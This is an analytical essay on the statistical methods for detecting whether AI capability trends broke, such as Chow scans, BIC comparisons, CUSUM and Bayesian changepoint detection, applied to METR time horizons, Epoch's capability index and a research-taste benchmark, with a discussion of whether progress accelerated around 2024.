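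METR has since extended the suite again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

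A horizon measured on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's models could handle only much shorter tasks inside the company than METR's trend implied, and that this internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. That is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a forecast of automation, but the horizon can still show a change of pace on the kind of task METR tests.

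### How closely the two measures agree

Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The fitted relationship is

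time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An extra 0.19 units of capability therefore doubles the predicted horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a doubling corresponded to about five points on the published index when it launched.

Predictions for individual models can still be far from the measured values. The formula gives about 15 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three hours for GPT-5, a twelvefold increase. METR's original measurements were 29 minutes and two hours 17 minutes, an increase of less than fivefold. A high R² is also easier to get when both measures rise over time, as measures of an improving technology do. The high R² is evidence that both measures track something general, but weaker evidence that their trends would change at the same time.

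### The problem with the vertical axis

Both measures may rank models sensibly but still get the distances between them wrong, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. We can say that progress sped up only if we know that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom.

The ECI's S-shaped curve determines which improvements count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does one from 50% to 73%. These are equal because of the choice of curve (σ), not because of any measurement of ability, and other curves fit about as well. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explains 86.8% of the variation in benchmark scores, while the S-curve explains 86.4%. Lewis accepts that using another reasonable curve would barely change the broad picture.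 The larger assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

Time horizons are measured in real units of time, but equal increases in time may not be equal increases in capability either. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis prefers to use the logarithm, partly because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on some tasks taken from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

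The logarithm of a model's horizon is also almost a linear function of the share of METR's tasks that the model completes, with the horizon doubling for about every six additional percentage points. So the exponential growth in horizons and the roughly linear growth in the ECI are largely the same trend measured on different scales.

In its FAQ, Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and it regards relative changes in slope as meaningful. But the original capability scores made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier step had impressed many users more. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse early data might have caused the mismatch, or that models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 less surprising.

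### Which breaks survive a change of scale

The objection weakens some claims about a break more than others. We can see this by changing the scale of two invented histories, one with steady progress and one in which the rate doubles after two years.

| Year | Steady progress (C) | Steady progress, plotted as 2^C | Rate doubles after year 2 | The same, with steps above 2 counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
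| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 |

If we plot 2^C, steady progress looks four times as fast in the last two years as in the first two. The scale in the last column makes a real doubling of the rate look like a straight line. Both changes of scale preserve the order of the models, so we cannot determine from a ranking which column is right.

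A sharp kink survives a change of scale better than a gradual acceleration does. If C is the score on the old scale and y = g(C) is the score on the new one, the rate of progress on the new scale is g′(C) times the rate on the old. C is almost the same just before and just after a kink, so g′(C) cancels in the ratio of the two rates. A doubling of the rate therefore remains a doubling at that moment on any smooth scale. A new scale can hide the kink only if it bends at exactly the level the frontier had reached, as in the last column.

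This protection is weaker in real data, because estimating a rate takes many models released over a year or more, and g′(C) may change a lot in that time. A slope ratio based on several years on each side of a breakpoint therefore depends on the scale, even if the kink itself does not. The size of a jump in points also depends on the scale. Its size in years depends less on the scale if the jump is small, because the forecaster then extends the old trend only a short way.

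Lewis proposes a reason why the axis might bend where a break seems to occur. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite consists of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many actions in a row. As in the ten-step example, a small gain in accuracy on each step can produce a large gain on the whole task. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Frontier models made that move around the time their trend steepened in 2024.

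Something similar may affect the ECI. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The fit can correct for steeper slopes, but not for a gradual change in what "general capability" means. If both measures bend for this reason, their agreement doesn't independently confirm that AI progress accelerated. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress had really accelerated and the index had measured it correctly.

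METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

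Fithian's correction weakens the case for an acceleration before late 2024 and strengthens the case for one afterwards. METR's estimates of the horizon are between three and six minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The frontier spent most of that period in the easy stretch, where even steady progress would make the horizon grow quickly. The same progress should have produced slower growth after 30 minutes, but the horizon more than quadrupled in the next ten months.

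Testing predictions on new data also partly answers Lewis. Fithian's version predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did, which is a good reason to prefer it for converting human time to difficulty. But better predictions cannot establish the true spacing of capability, because anyone can stretch the whole scale, change the S-curve to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores.

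Forecasting future models' scores is a more useful test. If a straight line on some scale has predicted new releases well for years and then starts to fail, something has changed, even if nobody knows how much ability a point represents. The change could be in the tests, so forecasters should also check whether the line fails on a fixed set of benchmarks. They can do this for only a few years at a time, because the best models eventually saturate any fixed set.

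## Which statistical methods can show that a trend has broken?

Even when AI progresses steadily, individual models score a few points above or below the trend line. A forecaster has to decide when these misses are too large or too persistent to be noise. Most methods build on a regression that allows for both kinds of break:

y = a + bt + c·1(t ≥ τ) + d(t − τ)·1(t ≥ τ)

Here y is the capability score, t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The term 1(t ≥ τ) equals 1 from the breakpoint onwards and 0 before it. The old trend starts at a and rises by b per year. The coefficient c is the jump and d is the change in slope, so the new slope is b + d and the slope ratio is (b + d)/b. If c and d are both zero, the formula describes a single straight line.

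Estima, a maker of statistical software, calls a change in level alone a "crash", a change in rate alone a "join" and a change in both a "full break". Epoch AI fitted a join to the ECI, fixing c at zero so that the two lines meet at the breakpoint. The result is easy to read, but the regression can represent a jump only as a change in slope.

Suppose five models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 104, 108, 112 and 120. The first four scores rise by 4 points each time. If two lines are fitted to the scores and must meet at 112, the second line rises by 8 points per release, so the slope ratio is 2. But only the last score departs from the original trend, so the same five scores also fit a one-off jump of 4 points, or a steady trend with one lucky result at the end.

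### Testing one date or many

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The Chow test compares how well one line and two lines fit the data:

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁) ÷ 2] ÷ [SSE₁ ÷ (n − 4)]

SSE₀ is the sum of the squared misses around a single line, SSE₁ is the same sum around two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 is the number of coefficients that a full break adds (c and d), and the 4 is the number of coefficients in two lines. A large F means that the break removes much more error than two extra coefficients would remove just by fitting noise.

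For example, eight models released six months apart might score 100, 105, 107, 112, 120, 127, 137 and 144. The squared misses add up to 53.9 around a single line, but only 3.6 around two lines, one fitted to the first four models and the other to the last four. F is therefore 27.9. With eight models and no break, F would exceed 6.9 only 5% of the time if the errors were independent and normally distributed.

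Researchers usually don't know the date of a break in advance, so they compute F for every possible breakpoint and take the highest value. If each side needs at least three models, this example has three possible breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points per release before | Jump (c) | Points per release after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth model | 3.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Fifth model | 3.8 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 27.9 |
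| Sixth model | 4.7 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The F-statistic is highest when the break is placed at the fourth model, and the break there is almost entirely a change in slope. But placing the break one release later fits nearly as well, and that fit includes a jump larger than the earlier progress per release. The trend in these scores clearly changed, but we can't tell whether the scores also jumped.

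A scan over many dates needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date, because in a series without a break it returns the date at which the noise looks most like one. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, explains that the usual theory fails because the break date τ has no meaning if the trend never broke.

Andrews (2003) gives large-sample thresholds in a corrected table. For two coefficients and a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is 5.97 at a single date and 11.72 for a scan that excludes the first and last 15% of the sample. The statistic in the table is about twice F, so these thresholds correspond to F values of about 3.0 and 5.9. Noise alone would exceed the scan's threshold about once in 350 tries at a single date fixed in advance.

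Even the stricter threshold can be much too lenient in small samples. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) scanned for a break in a seven-coefficient regression for forecasting US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, and according to the table, noise would produce a value this large only 0.8% of the time. Hansen then used a bootstrap, simulating many series without a break and scanning each one. The simulated statistic was at least as large 10.6% of the time, so the apparent break was no longer significant. Hansen's data had around 200 points, while a typical series of frontier AI models has about 20.

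AI trends also violate the table's assumption that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, because the calendar date, which is the explanatory variable in a trend, only increases. For both reasons, thresholds simulated for the particular series are more reliable than published ones.

Excluding the ends of the sample is a problem for forecasters, who usually care most about the newest models. Hansen describes a separate test for the end of the sample, which compares the misses of the last few observations with those of every earlier run of the same length. If three new models follow 14 old ones, there are only 12 earlier runs, so the p-value can change only in steps of about 8 percentage points, and the test can flag only the most extreme changes.

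Finding a break is easier than dating it. Hansen looked at the fall in the volatility of US GDP in the early 1980s, a strong and well-known break. One standard method put it between the second and fourth quarters of 1983, with 90% confidence. Another gave a range from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen recommends calculating both, because the first tends to give intervals that are too narrow when a break is small or moderate, and the second may give intervals that are too wide.

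A series may also contain more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for the number of breaks. A simpler procedure is to find one break, split the series there and scan each part again, but a series of 20 models soon becomes too short to split.

### Choosing between curves

Another approach is to fit several curves and give each a score that penalises complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

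BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + p ln n

where p is the number of fitted parameters, including the breakpoint. A better fit lowers the first term and each extra parameter raises the second, so the curve with the lowest BIC wins.

A join has two more parameters than a straight line, d and τ. With 17 models, they raise the second term of the BIC, the penalty, by 2 ln 17, or 5.7, so the break lowers the BIC only if it removes at least 28% of the squared error. This is a weaker requirement than the comparable threshold in Andrews' table for a scan with one changing coefficient, which is 7.12 at a false positive rate of 10% and 8.68 at 5%. The added penalty would reach 8.68 only with about 77 models. In a short series, a lower BIC for a broken trend is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter and makes no further allowance for the search over dates.

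Forecasters can also compare curves by how well they would have predicted later models. In expanding-window cross-validation, they fit each curve to the earliest models, record its errors on later ones, then add one more model to the fit and repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves this way, mainly by their errors over the following six months.

The table shows what one more model can add to the series that ended at 120. It gives the error that each of three curves, fitted to the first five scores, would make in predicting a sixth.

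| Sixth score | Straight line (predicts 123.2) | Jump, then old rate (predicts 124) | Doubled rate (predicts 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 124 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |

A sixth score of 120 would be exactly on the original trend, so the fifth model's score would have been only a temporary rise above it. A score of 128 would favour the doubled rate. If scores normally vary by 3 or 4 points, however, choosing between these explanations with any confidence would require scores from several more models.

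Cross-validation also helps guard against curves that fit past data well but predict badly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to METR's exponential trend that combines two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and projects that capabilities will soon level off. It assesses the fit on the same AI models used to estimate the curves, because there were so few. But a more flexible curve can nearly always fit the data better, and the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. A good fit to past models is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, and METR's November 2026 update still showed progress on the kinds of tasks it measures.

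### Watching for a break as new models arrive

The methods above treat the data as a finished series. Sequential methods update the evidence after each release, so they suit a forecaster who wants to notice a break early.

The oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The forecaster extends the old trend and expresses each new model's distance above it in standard deviations, zₜ. The running total is

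Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

where k is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. Suppose k is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and six successive models beat the trend by 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations. None of these is surprising by itself, but S rises to 0.7, 1.1, 2.0, 2.6, 3.4 and finally 4.4, so the sixth model triggers the alarm.

A CUSUM alarm does not show what kind of break occurred. A jump is more likely if the misses stay about the same size, and a change in slope is more likely if they keep growing. The method also needs a good estimate of the old trend. If that estimate is slightly too low, the misses grow with every release, and S will eventually pass the threshold even if the trend hasn't broken.

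Bayesian online changepoint detection gives probabilities instead of raising an alarm. After each release, it assigns a probability to every possible number of models since the last break. Each possibility becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted the new score, and the method always allows some chance that a break has just happened.

For example, suppose the forecaster expects a break about once in 20 releases. The next score should fall around the old trend's prediction with a standard deviation of 1 point if the trend holds and 5 points if it breaks. If the next model scores 3 points above the prediction, that result is about 15 times as likely with a break as without one, so the probability of a break rises from 5% to 44%. If the forecaster had expected a break once in 100 releases, the probability would rise only to 13%.

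The calculation is useful because, unlike the other methods, it requires the forecaster to state how common breaks are. But there is little data to base that number on. The method can also mistake a single odd result for a break if its assumptions understate how often large errors occur.

### Tests for gradual acceleration

Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations may be continuous, in which case searching for a single breakpoint is the wrong method. A scan will often find a break in the middle of a smooth curve. The simplest alternative is to add a t² term to the straight line and test whether its coefficient is positive. A trend with a kink would often pass that test too, so the forecaster still has to compare the kinked line with the quadratic curve, ideally by how well they predict new AI models.

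Derivative tests are meant to measure acceleration directly. The first derivative of capability is the rate of progress, the second is the acceleration, and the third is how fast the acceleration changes. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) calls a positive third derivative a "jolt" and proposes a test for it. The method smooths the scores, fits a curve, estimates the derivatives and looks for a sustained period when the third derivative is positive. To make different measures comparable, Orban divides the third derivative by the current level of capability.

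Orban tested a detector on simulated series, some with a jolt and some without:

| Noise | Jolts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These rates look good, but the study did not apply the detector to real AI scores, because Orban found no series that was long and consistent enough. Noise is a serious problem for third derivatives. For four evenly spaced scores, the nearest equivalent to a third derivative is y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in this combination has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Smoothing reduces the error, but it also blurs sudden changes.

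A positive third derivative, or "jolt", is also a poor definition of acceleration. Exponential growth always has one, even though its doubling time never changes. Orban acknowledges that a jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. An index that gains 16 more points each year than the year before is accelerating, but its third derivative is zero. The result also depends heavily on the vertical axis, because taking logarithms removes an exponential's jolt.

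### How well detection works on simulated data

Researchers can measure how often a method misses real breaks or finds false ones by running it on simulated data, where they know the true trend. Ho and colleagues tested their method this way. In their simulations, the capability of new models rose steadily and then suddenly began to grow 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace. One typical set-up had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks.

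The researchers then tried to recover the acceleration from the benchmark scores alone. They estimated each model's capability and fitted two connected lines to the frontier, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a set threshold.

When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

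The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This makes the short delays less impressive, because a method that detects acceleration so easily will often do so soon after a real change.

These false positive rates limit how much an alarm should raise the estimated probability of a real acceleration. If a forecaster starts at 10% and the method never misses an acceleration, an alarm raises the probability to only 23% when the false positive rate is 38%. The probability would rise to 44% at the lowest false positive rate, 14%, and to 17% at the highest, 54%.

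Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that more principled methods, including sequential tests, might reduce the false positives. The method could also perform worse on real data, because the simulations assumed normally distributed errors. The real errors were consistent with that assumption in one statistical test but not in three others.

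### A scan on real models: TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied a Chow scan to a new measure of experimental research taste, their term for how well an AI model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. In each of the benchmark's eight AI research tasks, the tested model proposes experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries them out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

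The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the worse of the two final scores. They compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to multiples of the human baseline.

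The scan used 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and tested every release date with at least three models on each side. F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To judge whether this peak was significant, Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 series from a single unbroken line by resampling the errors around it, and repeated the scan on each. Fewer than one in a thousand of them had a peak as high. Two lines explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, compared with 82% for one line.

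The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval: 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The first interval is wide partly because only six of the 17 models came out before the break.

The second interval allows for uncertainty about the date. Jaffe and Sherburn created 1,000 versions of the data by resampling the tasks and then the attempts within each task, and chose the breakpoint again in each version. The breakpoint fell on 11 December in 48% of the versions and on the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%. Most of the rest fell on other nearby releases. Fixing the date at 11 December would have narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. The wider interval is the right one because they found the date by searching the same data.

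When Jaffe and Sherburn varied the reference models or other choices in the analysis, F still exceeded the 5% threshold in at least 91% of the resampled versions. The exception was leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the figure to 82%. They also plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of time and found a break at the same model. Faster growth in the ECI alone therefore can't explain the change, because the multiplier also began to rise faster for each ECI point.

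However, a second measure from the same attempts, the performance multiplier, showed no significant break. It compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how quickly the model got there, and it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Its highest F was 7.2, above the published large-sample threshold of about 5.9, so a researcher who relied on that threshold would probably have reported a second break. But 12% of the simulated series without a break had a peak at least as high.

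The performance and compute multipliers can differ because progress on a research task usually gets harder towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 80% of their final score after 10 hours and the full score after 40. A model that reaches 80% after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.25, while one that matches the expert after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, so a 25% better result quadruples the compute multiplier. In the real scores, Opus 5.5's performance multiplier was only 13% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its compute multiplier was 2.7 times as high.

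TasteVal is therefore good evidence that models began to save experimental computing time much faster around the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence that their underlying research ability broke from its trend, because steady improvement could produce a kink in the compute multiplier once models reached the stage where experts make slow progress. The tasks are also deliberately easy to score, so the pace may differ in research where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

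### Problems with the data

Many analyses include only models that set a new record. A record score is partly luck, and more releases give more chances for a lucky score. If random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among four equally capable models will be about 2 points above their true level on average, and the best among ten about 3 points above. Going from four to ten releases per half-year would therefore raise the record by about a point even if the models were no more capable.

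An ordinary regression weights every model equally, so a few months with many releases can dominate the fit. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and checks its results on four versions of the data. One version joins successive records with straight lines and takes a value for every day, which gives quiet periods their proper weight. But four years of releases might then become more than 1,400 daily values, and a researcher who treated them as independent in a Chow test or BIC would find breaks almost everywhere. Epoch AI instead compares curves by their prediction errors, and removes whole blocks of days to see whether the best curve changes.

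**Correlated errors.** Companies build new models on old ones and copy each other's methods, so a model above the trend is often followed by others above it, and such a run can look like a break. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, 17 models provide about as much information on the average level as six independent ones. Simulated thresholds don't automatically account for this correlation, because resampling errors one at a time removes it. Hansen warns that the bootstrap in the GDP example is valid only if errors are uncorrelated over time.

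Someone who sees a bend in a plot and then runs a Chow test at that date has already searched the dates by eye, so the threshold for a single date is too lenient. Matching the bend to an event, such as a famous model release, doesn't solve the problem, because AI companies release something notable almost every month. Testing several measures creates a similar problem. If a researcher tests five independent measures, each with a 5% false positive rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a break when none exists. A forecaster can avoid both problems by writing down the measure, the date and the threshold before the scores come in.

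## Did the trend in AI capabilities break before 2025?

Composite measures of AI capability rose considerably faster after the spring of 2024 than before it. Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to data on real frontier models and found the best breakpoint in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count an acceleration only if the ratio exceeded 2, so by their own rule they did not detect one. Missing the threshold so narrowly means little, because a threshold of 1.9 would have been just as defensible and the method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations.

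Epoch AI got a similar result from the published ECI. It fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 breakpoint dates, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. This is hardly independent confirmation, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores.

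Seventeen models are also a small sample for testing a break point found by searching. Two lines have a lower BIC than a single line (47.0 against 50.4), which implies that adding the break reduced the squared error by about 41%. The large-sample threshold for such a search, at a 5% false positive rate, is a reduction of about 40% for a series of this length. The break only just passes, and a threshold simulated for so few models might well be stricter.

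When Epoch AI resampled the data, a trend made of two lines scored better on BIC than a single line about 80% of the time. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the breakpoint. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much or when.

### The time horizon

METR's measurements also show faster growth in recent years, though they are less clear about 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, on the original tasks and on the enlarged suite:

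| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row uses their original scores in both columns. The periods also overlap. The last row includes 2025 models, so it does not show how fast the horizon grew in 2024 alone.

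In the original measurements, which Epoch AI lists, the record time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It grew by a factor of 7.3 in 21 months, or one doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run pace. The next increase by about the same factor, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, took only 11 months.

Progress in the earlier period looks somewhat faster on the enlarged suite, because METR lowered its estimate of GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months on the enlarged suite and every 6.9 months on the old one. Epoch AI found a breakpoint in the time horizon in October 2024, six months later than in the ECI and only shortly before 2025.

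METR already suspected a speed-up when it first published its time horizon measure in March 2025. It reported that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, only six data points supported that estimate. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the whole period from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did.

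### Separate lines for reasoning models

In its April 2026 comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It used item response theory to build the last two.

| Measure | Earliest date from which the curves had to forecast | Faster than one straight line? |
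|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Yes |
| Maths index | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | No |

The simplest curve was one straight line through all models. The second was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third allowed at most one breakpoint, chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The other five bent upwards without a break: a curve whose slope grew with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reached infinity at a finite date.

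On the first three measures, the two unconnected lines had the smallest errors over the following six months. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models, so this fit contains both a jump and a steeper slope. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data, including the one that corrects for more frequent releases.

The result is good evidence of an acceleration, but weaker evidence of a sharp break. On each individual measure, several of the smoothly bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The two lines also benefited from hindsight, since Epoch AI grouped the models after it knew how well reasoning models had done. Most of the scores used to test the predictions date from 2025 or later, so the study is better evidence of whether faster progress lasted than of what anyone could have measured in 2024.

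In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the two rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The line for reasoning models fits 13 records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and shows no obvious further bend.

The update also helps explain why the connected lines bend in April, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On that date, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet has to put the bend near that crossing, so a jump in September can look like a change of slope in the spring.

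However, models without reasoning also sped up in 2024. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The rate of 6 points a year therefore averages one flat year and one fast one, and progress in the fast year was not much slower than the later progress of reasoning models.

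The flat year may be partly a measurement error. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but the version OpenAI released three months later scores 121.9. If the first figure is a few points too high, the trend line for non-reasoning models should be steeper and the contrast with reasoning models smaller. The index has only five non-reasoning records before September 2024, too few to determine how much of the change came before reasoning models and how much came with them.

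### Could the benchmarks have produced the break?

All these measures might have changed pace because the tests changed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that newer benchmarks with steeper slopes, and the longer tasks in METR's suite, could have changed the trend on both scales at about the time reasoning models appeared.

If steeper benchmarks cause the bend, a measure that doesn't shift to steeper benchmarks should show no acceleration, and WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, shows none. A measure with a smaller shift should bend less. In the maths index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others, and Lewis thinks the index bends less than the ECI does, but admits this may be wishful thinking. METR also found a steeper trend in its original paper when it used only the longer tasks.

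WeirdML is weaker evidence against a general acceleration than it appears. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The benchmark also gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on those conditions. Progress on WeirdML may therefore actually have been steady while progress elsewhere accelerated.

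A bend in the scale also cannot explain why models released at the same time differ so much. Epoch AI gives o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.7. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model that month, scores 135.2, and GPT-4.5, another non-reasoning model, was still five points behind o1 two months later. All three score above the spring 2024 frontier, so stretching the scale above that level would have raised all of them. The benchmarks could explain the gap only if they favoured reasoning models in particular.

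Some benchmarks may well favor reasoning models, but ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, cannot have been designed with them in mind. An early version of OpenAI's o3 still made an enormous gain on it in December 2024. Fithian's correction for task difficulty also strengthened the case that growth in the time horizon accelerated after late 2024.

Recalculating the ECI for each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release would test this objection more directly. If the acceleration disappeared, the objection would be largely right. On present evidence, changes in the tests probably exaggerate the acceleration but are unlikely to account for all of it.

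The objection does weaken the claim that AI progress sped up in general. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. As Epoch AI notes, this makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, and progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

### What could people see on 31 December 2024?

The series above were not yet public at the end of 2024. METR published its time horizons in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published their scale later that year. Observers at the end of 2024 had scores on individual benchmarks, company announcements and an active debate about whether AI progress was slowing down.

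The first reasoning models had not settled that debate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the best scores known at the time. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, o1-preview and o1-mini solved 1% in a preliminary test, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2%. On RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning problems, o1-preview scored 0.60 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. METR also later measured a shorter time horizon for o1-preview than for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October.

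A simple forecast would not have given much warning of a break either. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They deliberately picked the least favourable moment for such a forecast, just before reasoning models arrived. The error was small even though every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster who compared predictions with results a few months later could easily have attributed the difference to noise.

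OpenAI's announcement of o3 in late December 2024 was much stronger evidence of a break in the trend. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 computing budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". o3 also raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%.

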